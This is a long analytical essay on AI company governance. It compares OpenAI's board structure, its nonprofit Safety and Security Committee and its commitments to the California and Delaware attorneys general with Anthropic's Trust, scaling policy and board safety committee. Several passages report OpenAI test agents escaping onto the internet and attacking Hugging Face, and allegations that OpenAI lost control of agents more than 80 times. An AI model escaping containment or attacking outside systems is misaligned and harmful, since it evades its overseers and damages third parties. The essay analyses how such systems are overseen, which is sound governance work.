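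DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale to Google, when they could still refuse to sell. Afterwards, independence required the consent of Google, which would lose the most from it. Fried similarly pointed out that OpenAI had to adapt its structure each time it needed money, whereas Anthropic's founders designed theirs deliberately. Anthropic adopted the Trust while its founders still had a largely free choice, but strengthening it now depends on people who would have to give up some of their own power.

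## Can outsiders make a board reform itself?

Outsiders have the most power over a board when the company still needs their consent. OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure, and they gave it in October 2025 in return for 20 commitments, several of which concern who sits on OpenAI's boards. Since then, the two states have had to rely on meetings, advance notice and lawsuits.

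### Why two states could bargain with OpenAI

State attorneys general make sure that charities use their assets for charitable purposes, and until 2025 a charity controlled OpenAI's whole business. Giving investors ordinary shares in that business risked taking something from the charity without fair payment, and the attorney general of Delaware or California could have sued to stop it.

Delaware had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there. The state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California had authority because its charity law also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

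California probably could not have ordered OpenAI to appoint more independent directors, since Delaware law governs how a Delaware corporation chooses its board. But it could require them in exchange for not suing over the charity's assets. Some campaigners wanted the state to act more aggressively. The *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to have OpenAI's charitable assets transferred to independent nonprofits. OpenAI (2025) replied that it was complying with all its legal obligations.

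OpenAI was also short of time. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional business, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* explained. A lawsuit by either state could have delayed the conversion, so OpenAI had good reason to accept conditions. Two months after the agreement with the states, the Japanese company SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI.

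### How the plan changed

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. That December, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit became a separate charity working on health care, education and science. In May 2025 it dropped that plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the revised plan. California Attorney General Bonta's investigation took a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

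The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Control of management | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints all the directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
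| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |

Jennings's office attributed OpenAI's change of course to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and the OpenAI Foundation has since acknowledged that they helped strengthen its governance. But OpenAI may also have wanted protection from a hostile takeover, since a company is very hard to take over when a friendly foundation appoints all its directors. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk.

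The directors also gave up little by accepting the Foundation's power to appoint them, because nearly all of them sat on its board. The states found it harder to get conditions that would have required individual directors to give up their seats or outside interests.

Investors kept one power over the PBC's directors. Stockholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but stockholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. As long as the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, the others would need about 90% of their own votes to remove a director it supported, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement.

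### Independent directors, as judged by the board

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records OpenAI's promises to California, and Delaware secured similar ones. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers of OpenAI and have no relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment". The PBC's own board decides whether a director meets this standard.

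OpenAI's independence standard is worded more strictly than Nasdaq's. Nasdaq asks a company's board whether a relationship "would interfere" with a director's independent judgment. Under OpenAI's standard, it should be enough that the relationship could interfere, and running one of OpenAI's customers plausibly could. But the directors apply the standard to one another, so a director who votes to disqualify a colleague for running a customer invites the same question about her own company.

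The PBC's board appears to have nine members, so at least five must be independent. Sam Altman can't count as independent because he is the chief executive. Of the other eight, five have the commercial ties to OpenAI or its market that Not For Private Gain listed. The board could disqualify at most three of those five without putting OpenAI in breach of the condition.

OpenAI could keep the independence standard but have Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two Foundation directors without seats on the PBC's board, jointly decide who meets it and send their reasons to both attorneys general. They would still be judging colleagues, but they would not be protecting their own status.

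The PBC must also have three committees made up entirely of independent directors: audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance. When the board judges which directors are independent, it therefore also determines who is eligible to set Altman's pay and examine the company's accounts. The nominations and governance committee can recommend PBC directors, but only the Foundation can appoint them.

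The nine directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each. Outside lawyers and the PBC's chief compliance officer help provide it. The officer's role is odd, because the training is meant to keep directors loyal to the mission rather than to private interests. Training can't remove a conflict between two duties, but it will make it harder for a director to claim in court that she didn't know which duty applied.

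### Did Christiano's appointment meet the deadline?

The states also wanted more people on the Foundation's board who were not on the PBC's. Delaware's condition was that within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation would have at least two such directors, including the chair of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). California's was that "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair would serve only on the Foundation's board. (NFP stands for nonprofit.)

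Christiano became a Foundation director on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. He and Kolter, the SSC's chair, made two Foundation-only directors, which satisfied Delaware's condition. California's condition uses the word "current", which could mean anyone serving as a Foundation director when the deadline arrived, or only someone who was already a director in October 2025. Christiano counts under the first reading. Under the second, one of the dual-board directors had to give up a seat on the PBC's board.

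According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page marking the agreement's first anniversary, none of them had done so by then. The page still treated California's condition as met, "but just barely", and did not discuss the word "current".

The narrower reading fits California's text better. Courts usually try to give every word of an agreement some effect, and "current" adds nothing if it covers whoever is on the board. However, a court would probably accept Christiano's appointment. The two attorneys general worked together and finished within a day of each other, so they probably thought they were getting the same commitment. A newcomer also serves the purpose of the condition at least as well as someone who has spent a year on the PBC's board.

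His role as a non-voting observer at the PBC shouldn't disqualify him either. The memorandum bars the SSC's chair from being a PBC director but, in the same paragraph, gives the chair full rights to observe the PBC's meetings. OpenAI and California evidently thought someone could observe the PBC's board while belonging only to the other board.

The narrower reading would have shifted more power, though. Currently, winning a vote at the Foundation takes four dissenters on the PBC's board, joined by Kolter and Christiano. If one dual-board director had also left the PBC's board, there would be three Foundation-only directors, and three dissenters on the PBC's board would be enough.

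*OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment more of a publicity move than a sign of proactive governance. In July OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The OpenAI Foundation instead linked the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general. The incident may well have influenced the choice of a safety researcher, but OpenAI had to choose someone by the end of October anyway.

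### What campaigners could verify

Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain published a review of all 20 commitments. Its authors came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, two groups that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan. The table gives the review's findings on board membership.

| Condition | Finding in September 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
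| Majority of independent PBC directors | Potentially noncompliant | Altman is the only manager on the board, but most directors have commercial ties |
| Three independent committees | Uncertain | OpenAI had not confirmed that they existed or who was on them |
| Annual training | Presumed compliant | OpenAI had not confirmed it publicly, and the authors did not expect it to |
| Another Foundation-only director | To be determined | OpenAI had not yet named one |

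Christiano's appointment has since made the last entry out of date. The finding on committees was also a little harsh, because Asianet Newsable had reported in July that Robin Vince would chair the audit committee.

Of the 20 commitments, the assessment rated five as compliant, eight as presumed compliant and three as potentially noncompliant. It did not declare a definite breach of any. This is fairly good news for OpenAI, given that the assessment came from opponents of the original plan. But it also shows how little outsiders can check, since the eight "presumed compliant" ratings rested largely on an absence of bad news.

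The authors asked OpenAI to name the directors it considers independent and explain its standard in its first annual report on its mission, which the agreements require. They also asked how directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts between their duties and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. OpenAI had not responded to a similar question during its restructuring, when CalMatters, a California news organisation, asked what safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence.

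### Enforcing, changing or ending the agreement

The California memorandum, whose only parties are the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit, has no expiry date and ends only if both consent in writing. It has no amendment procedure, so changing a term would in practice require both to agree too. If they disagree about what it means, the San Francisco Superior Court decides. The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Members of the public who think OpenAI has broken one can complain to the state, but the memorandum gives them no right to sue.

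The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control at the PBC, a change to its mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Foundation's Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice period doesn't start until the notice is complete, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But the attorney general has no veto, so he would need a court order to stop a change that OpenAI was determined to make.

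None of the conditions on board membership requires OpenAI to tell the state when it decides that a director is independent. Suppose the PBC's board decides that a supplier's chief executive is independent and puts her on the compensation committee. The state might learn of this only by asking at one of its meetings with OpenAI, held quarterly with the PBC's senior staff and twice a year with members of a Foundation committee. If OpenAI had to report every decision about independence, the state would learn of them without asking, and reporting them would take OpenAI almost no effort.

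The Foundation's board may also give up its Class N shares, and with them its power to appoint the PBC's directors. That would presumably count as a change of control, so the state would get 21 days' notice. A campaigner raised a related concern with federal regulators, that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). That would preserve the safety mandate on paper, but a body with no money at risk would control a company that the public might by then partly own.

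In May 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. Teri Olle, one of its members, argued that evidence from Musk's lawsuit showed disregard for OpenAI's nonprofit status, according to the Economic Security Project. The memorandum may let Bonta revisit the agreement, because his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts. However, investors have put tens of billions of dollars into the new structure since then, and a court would be reluctant to undo it. Bonta could have asked for more in 2025, when OpenAI still needed his answer.

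### California's lawsuit

After the restructuring, Jennings warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", but California sued first. Bonta investigated the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena in September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC.

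The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give the state detailed information about the incidents. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified.

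Bonta brought the case under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than for breach of the memorandum, so a state can bring similar claims against Anthropic, Google or Meta, none of which is controlled by a charity. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more than the fines, which would be small for companies of this size. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, so even 10,000 violations would cost the Foundation and the PBC $50 million between them.

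Such an order might not change who sits on the board, but a settlement could. OpenAI hopes to go public in 2027 and would probably like to resolve the case first. Bonta would then be in much the same position as in 2025, when OpenAI wanted his cooperation and had a reason to hurry. He could ask for a fixed number of Foundation-only directors, or for someone other than the PBC's board to decide who is independent.

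### What Musk's lawsuit achieved

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued to stop the restructuring and wanted California to join his suit. Bonta's office declined in April 2025 because it did not see how the suit served the public interest, Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. KTVU reported that the case went to trial in 2026, the jury sided with OpenAI and the court dismissed the suit. Musk therefore won no changes to OpenAI's board.

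The trial did force directors and executives to answer questions under oath. Much of what the public knows about Altman's firing comes from their testimony, and Not For Private Gain relied on Kolter's testimony to conclude that OpenAI was honouring the SSC's power to delay models. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He had been asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as a full account of its role. Still, he might have been expected to mention that the Foundation can halt the release of a model.

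Lawsuits are an unreliable way to get such information. Musk could afford years of litigation against a company that competes with his own, but few people who worry about OpenAI's governance could. The questions lawyers ask also depend on what the plaintiff needs to prove, and Musk's lawyers had no particular reason to ask whether Nubank's chief executive counts as independent.

### Disclosure and Nasdaq's rules

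Going public would require OpenAI to disclose more about its directors than any of its current agreements do. OpenAI filed paperwork for a listing in June 2026 but now plans to go public in 2027, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Federal rules would require its prospectus to name the directors whom the board considers independent and to describe, for each one, the kinds of relationship the board considered in judging independence. Investors could sue if the prospectus were materially misleading, so OpenAI would have a strong reason to be accurate.

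Stock exchanges set rules about who can be on a board. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors, and only independent directors may set executives' pay or choose nominees. It also has tests of independence that a board can't waive. For example, a director isn't independent if she has worked for the company in the past three years, or has received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period for anything other than board service. OpenAI's agreements with the states have only one comparable test, the ban on employees and managers.

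Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from most of these requirements. A company is controlled if one person, group or other company holds more than half the voting power for electing directors. It needs neither a majority of independent directors nor independent committees for pay and nominations. It must still have an independent audit committee, hold regular meetings of its independent directors without managers present, and disclose that it is using the exemption.

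Independence rules mainly protect scattered stockholders from managers, so the exemption makes sense when an owner has enough votes to replace the whole board and protect its own investment. The argument is weaker for a safety mandate, because the people who need protecting are members of the public, who have no votes.

Anthropic could probably meet the requirement for an independent majority without the exemption, since only two of its six directors in October 2026 were executives. It uses the exemption on the nominating committee, where it has the most effect on the balance of power. Nasdaq's rules would normally bar Daniela Amodei, the company's president, from that committee. If Anthropic gave up the exemption there, independent directors would decide whether to accept the Trust's choice for the seventh seat, and the founders would lose their most direct way of blocking it.

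OpenAI would probably also qualify as a controlled company, because the Foundation appoints every PBC director. But its agreements with California and Delaware would still require an independent majority and independent committees, even though Nasdaq would waive those rules. Anthropic would not have to follow them, because it never needed a state's permission to restructure a charity.

Anthropic is unlikely to lose the exemption soon. If stockholders ended the Trust and its seats went to a general vote, Founder LLC would have 50.1% of that vote, so Anthropic would still be a controlled company. If the founders' special share disappeared first, the Trust would still elect the majority. Anthropic would have to follow the standard rules only after the Trust and the founders had both lost their power, and Nasdaq would then give it a year to comply.

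## How does a safety mandate change the board's design?

OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware limit who can be a director, narrow what directors may consider when a decision concerns safety, and confirm that a committee of the nonprofit can stop the company from releasing a model. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, weigh safety against other interests, and its chief executive normally helps decide whether a model is safe enough, although the board can overrule him.

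A company that adopts a safety mandate has to decide whose interests its directors serve, which decisions they must see, who can stop a release and how those people learn that something is wrong. The last of these is easy to neglect, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

### A duty to consider only the mission

OpenAI Group PBC's directors balance the usual three interests on most matters. On safety and security issues, however, its certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", according to the memorandum published by the California Department of Justice. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

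The rule would matter when a safeguard is expensive. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Directors of an ordinary PBC deciding whether to keep such monitoring could weigh the gain in safety against the lost profit. OpenAI's directors may not count the lost profit at all, but they could still argue that the computing power would serve humanity better if it trained new models.

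A director can therefore consider only the mission and still not put safety first. She can favour an early release because she thinks the model will speed up medical research, or because its revenue will pay for more safety work. A director who privately cares about the share price can give the same reasons.

A lot also depends on what counts as a safety issue, which the memorandum doesn't define. Launching a model that can write malware clearly counts. A budget that cuts the safety team's computing power might count too, as might a contract that promises a customer a new model by June. If the directors treat the budget and the contract as ordinary business, they can weigh profit again, and the contract may later make it harder to delay the model.

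There is also some legal doubt about the rule. Delaware's statute tells PBC directors to balance three interests, and a certificate of incorporation can't contradict a statute. OpenAI is probably relying on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate code, which the memorandum cites. That section puts the board in charge of a corporation unless the certificate provides otherwise. No court appears to have ruled on whether this exception is enough to permit the rule.

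The rule is still worth having. A director of an ordinary PBC can openly oppose a delay because it would cost stockholders too much. An OpenAI director would have to give a different reason, and her colleagues could ask whether it was true.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Sam Altman was an early member but had left by that September, when the members were Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation and has authority over model development and deployment across OpenAI. The Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee in September 2026, so it has five members if nobody else has left or joined.

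The memorandum gives the committee two main powers. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards, including halting a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. OpenAI (2025) had told governments in February that the SSC could delay a release until the company resolved safety concerns. The states mainly made these powers harder to remove quietly. OpenAI must give California a copy of the contract and notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

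A tied vote or a missed meeting stops a release if the committee must approve it, but lets the release go ahead if the committee can only order a halt. The memorandum contains both an approval right and a power to halt, but requires the approval right to be "consistent with current practice". In practice, OpenAI's executives decide and the SSC oversees them, which seems closer to a power to halt.

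If all five members vote and a majority decides, a halt takes three votes. Kolter and Christiano, the only members who don't also sit on the PBC's board, would need one of the other three to join them. Before Christiano joined, Kolter needed two of them. If D'Angelo stepped aside because his company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer, the remaining four could tie. A tie would block a release that needed the committee's approval, but would let it proceed if the committee had to order a halt.

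D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman may also have to judge a release they have already supported as directors of the PBC. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the agreement protected the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals. The obvious improvement would be to give Foundation-only directors a majority on the committee, which would require at least one more such director.

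The SSC's chair cannot be a PBC director but can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about AI safety. This makes it hard for the board to keep a safety problem from him, but it doesn't help if managers keep the problem from the board. In 2023, seeing the board's papers would have revealed little about the reviews OpenAI had skipped, because the directors didn't know about them.

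The memorandum partly remedies this by requiring the PBC to give the Foundation reasonable access to its employees, research and models, free of charge. The Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree, and the PBC can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. The SSC could presumably use this right to borrow engineers and have them repeat a doubtful safety test. But those engineers would still work for the PBC, and some might hesitate to embarrass the managers who decide their promotions. A few researchers employed by the Foundation and reporting to Kolter would be more independent.

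### How a model gets released at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. The current version appears to be from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was preparing a new version after an unreleased model, Astra, came close to the framework's highest danger level in cybersecurity. But *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 version, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a replacement since. The company also uses a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for California and European law.

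The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. Astra was the first model to be rated Critical. OpenAI gave it that rating because, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

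Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model like Astra. Its staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group judges how much risk remains and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject that recommendation. Stokel-Walker reports that chief executive Altman or a designated alternative makes the final decision. The SSC oversees the decision.

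The SSC can stop a release even if the advisory group and Altman both support it. For example, its members might think that outside testers had too little time to attack the safeguards, and hold the model back for another month. They could do this even if the model had met every threshold, because the SSC's power doesn't depend on the thresholds. This is sensible, since people set thresholds in advance for dangers they can already imagine.

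The SSC matters even more if the advisory group opposes the release and Altman overrules it. The PBC's board could step in, but the framework gives that role to the SSC. OpenAI promised in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, but in this case those leaders would be the ones who had rejected the advice. The advisory group could avoid this problem by sending its recommendation to the SSC and Altman at the same time.

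A veto over releases may also come too late to prevent harm. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, therefore sets out separate safeguards for research, for use inside the company and for public release. The SSC has authority over model development, but the strongest measure the memorandum mentions is halting a release, so it is unclear whether the committee could also stop a training run.

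That summer, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, while it improved its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The SSC should be able to order such a pause itself, and OpenAI and California could easily amend the memorandum to make that clear.

### Anthropic's board and its safety committee

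Anthropic's directors balance the usual three interests in every decision, including those about safety, and no rule requires them to consider only the mission. NDTV Profit reported that the company warned investors its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, but the duty to balance interests rarely requires this.

In October 2026 the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, KSL reported. Anthropic appears not to have published the committee's charter, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee can delay a release or only advise the other directors. Delaware law would let the board give it either role.

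Under Delaware's default rules, a committee of two can make a decision only if both members attend and agree, so this one could not act if Liddell were ill or disagreed with Narasimhan. A third member with experience in AI safety would fix this and add knowledge that neither of them has.

### Who decides under Anthropic's scaling policy?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify them. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to develop or deploy the models. The board and the Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards.

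An important exception applies when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but that its own models add little to that risk because competitors offer similar ones. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which gives the Trust something close to a veto.

Suppose Anthropic's staff find that a new model could help criminals shut down hospitals. If they recommend going ahead because a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. If they recommend going ahead because the model's medical benefits outweigh the danger, Amodei and the scaling officer can decide without that approval. Since the danger to hospitals is the same in both cases, requiring approval whenever a report finds a high risk, whatever the justification, would be safer.

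The policy also leaves judgment calls about how to interpret it to the scaling officer, so the officer could decide that a comparison with rivals played only a minor role and that no outside approval was needed. The board could overrule that reading, but it might not learn of the decision until afterwards.

Another weakness is timing, because Anthropic can release a new model between Risk Reports. If that model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis, but the policy doesn't clearly require the board or the Trust to approve that analysis.

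Anthropic's earlier policies relied more on fixed rules. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version specified the safeguards required at each level of capability, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing in some circumstances. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

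That argument may be right, but it makes the choice of decision-maker more important. A director without technical training can check whether a company has installed a required safeguard. Judging whether a model's benefits justify its risks is much harder, and reasonable people will disagree. Anthropic moved towards this kind of judgment but still left most of the decisions to its chief executive and a member of his staff.

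### What the Trust can do

Anthropic regularly briefs the trustees on training, tests and safeguards for its Risk Reports. As Morley and colleagues explained in 2023, the company's certificate also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain key actions, though it is unclear whether launching a new model is one of them. According to Anthropic, the trustees advise the board and management on critical decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society. Management does not have to follow this advice.

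The trustees have more leverage because they can request an outside review. If they doubt a Risk Report, they can require Anthropic to have experts review all or part of it, and they must approve the experts. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewers see nearly everything that Anthropic removed from the public version. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days but doesn't promise to wait for them before releasing a model.

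Anthropic's board also gets information from employees, through a system that could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports, and staff can file anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy. The board receives quarterly updates on these complaints, and the company must promptly tell it about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. At least one director must receive any complaint about the scaling officer.

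Anthropic's board can block a release, because Delaware law lets a board overrule its chief executive. But the directors have to find out in time, and a majority of them has to vote to block it. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required managers to defer to the board on a release.

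The Trust can directly block Anthropic only when the policy requires its approval. In other cases it has to persuade or replace directors. Even that right is insecure, because the board only has to consult the trustees before changing the policy. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on safety decisions | Directors consider only the mission | Directors balance stockholders' interests, those of people affected and the public benefit |
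| Veto over releases | The SSC can halt a release; the PBC's board can also overrule the chief executive | The board can overrule the chief executive; the Trust's approval is necessary only in some cases |
| Information | The SSC's chair attends the PBC's board meetings and receives the directors' papers | The board and the Trust receive Risk Reports, usually after management's decision; the Trust gets notice of certain actions |
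| Membership | Five Foundation directors on the SSC, three of whom are also on the PBC's board | Two directors on the safety committee, both chosen by the Trust; trustees have no financial stake |
| Staff | The Foundation can use the PBC's employees | No separate staff announced; the Trust can request outside reviewers |

OpenAI has the stronger veto, while Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business than most members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic could match OpenAI's veto by letting its own safety and risk committee suspend any release until the full board has voted. Either of the committee's two members should be able to use this power alone, since a short delay does much less harm than a catastrophe.

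### Should the law require a safety committee?

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to set up safety committees. Fan and Nguyen think state corporate law should require one at every AI startup. It would be similar to the audit, pay and nominating committees that federal rules already cover at listed companies. Three independent directors, all experts in the field, would examine the company's risks, commission regular audits and recommend safety rules to the board.

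Fan and Nguyen partly base their case on OpenAI's loss of safety staff. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, and several colleagues had also left. Fan and Nguyen take this as a sign that a nonprofit controlling a company doesn't work. The departures show that some experts had lost confidence in OpenAI, but not that a committee would have kept them. OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 as well.

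Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would meet the proposed standard today. Anthropic's committee has only two members, and neither is an AI safety expert. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has two AI safety researchers among its five members, but it belongs to the nonprofit rather than the company's board. A law that counted only committees of the company's board could therefore make OpenAI create a second safety committee that is less independent of the business than the first.

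The proposal's greatest strength is that a company couldn't abolish the committee when it became inconvenient. But the committee would make recommendations to the board without the power to stop a release, which is the proposal's greatest weakness. Fan and Nguyen describe the committee's work partly in terms of AI's risks to the corporation and the benefit to shareholders, which is too narrow for a technology whose worst effects could fall on other people.

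They also suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, a trade group for startup investors, could publish a list of candidates. A scientific body would be a better choice, because investors shouldn't control the pool of people who may have to delay their returns. A company could also avoid a Delaware law by reincorporating in another state.

Audit committees are a useful but incomplete comparison, because their members can rely on accounting standards and on outside auditors who have checked many similar companies. AI safety has little of either so far. Anthropic calls its outside reviews an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for conducting them. Without agreed tests, three experts on a committee could disagree about the same results, and management could follow whichever expert it preferred. A legal requirement would work better with common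 testing standards and a right to hire independent advisers.

### Lessons from Meta's Oversight Board

Another approach is to put the decision outside the company. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two members of the body that reviews Meta's decisions about social media posts, recommends giving overseers binding powers and funding that the company can't withdraw. Members should serve fixed, staggered terms, be removable only for cause, control who joins them and come from different parts of the world. They should publish their reasons, and the company should have to respond publicly even to advice it rejects.

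The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions on whether Meta should keep or remove content. It has also made over 300 recommendations, and by the Board's count Meta has adopted about three-quarters of them at least in part. Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in presenting their institution as a model, though they admit it is far from perfect.

The record of Meta's Oversight Board is less relevant to AI releases than it appears from the numbers. Meta loses almost nothing by restoring a single post, while delaying a new model could cost an AI developer billions of dollars. Meta can also usually correct a mistake about a post, but if a developer releases a model's underlying files and the model turns out to help people build weapons, nobody can take back every copy. An AI overseer therefore needs to act before the release, with better technical information and against much stronger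 commercial pressure.

The advice on independence still applies. Yoshino and Lemos criticise Anthropic's Trust because its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms and stockholders can override it through powers that are poorly understood. They don't assess OpenAI's SSC, but by the same criteria it would do well on binding power and badly on openness, since OpenAI doesn't routinely publish the committee's reasons for allowing a release. OpenAI could publish a short statement for each major model, listing the evidence the committee saw and any safeguards it required but leaving out flaws that attackers could use.

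### Could a safety committee make other directors careless?

When a few directors are assigned to read safety reports, the others have less reason to read them. Most of OpenAI Group PBC's directors don't sit on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). They could approve an ambitious launch date, believing the SSC will object if the model is dangerous. But the SSC might hesitate to stop a launch that the board had approved and customers were expecting, so each group would be relying on the other to be careful.

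At Anthropic, the other directors could still have to decide whether to overrule the chief executive, so their lack of attention might matter more. If Narasimhan and Liddell recommended a delay, colleagues who hadn't followed the testing would have to choose between the committee's judgment and Amodei's. Many directors would find it easier to trust the chief executive, whom they know well and who understands the technology.

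Abolishing the committees would probably make this worse, because safety reports are long and technical, and directors with other jobs are unlikely to study them if nobody is specifically responsible for doing so. The committee should instead send its findings to every director before a major release, and the company's board should then hold a recorded vote. At OpenAI, that vote should come before the SSC decides, so that the PBC's directors can't hold off until they see whether the SSC objects.

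## Who checks the safety overseers?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a model's release, and it has slowed the company down. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified about this on 12 May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He also said that its members had delayed models on many other occasions by asking questions or requesting more data before their final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

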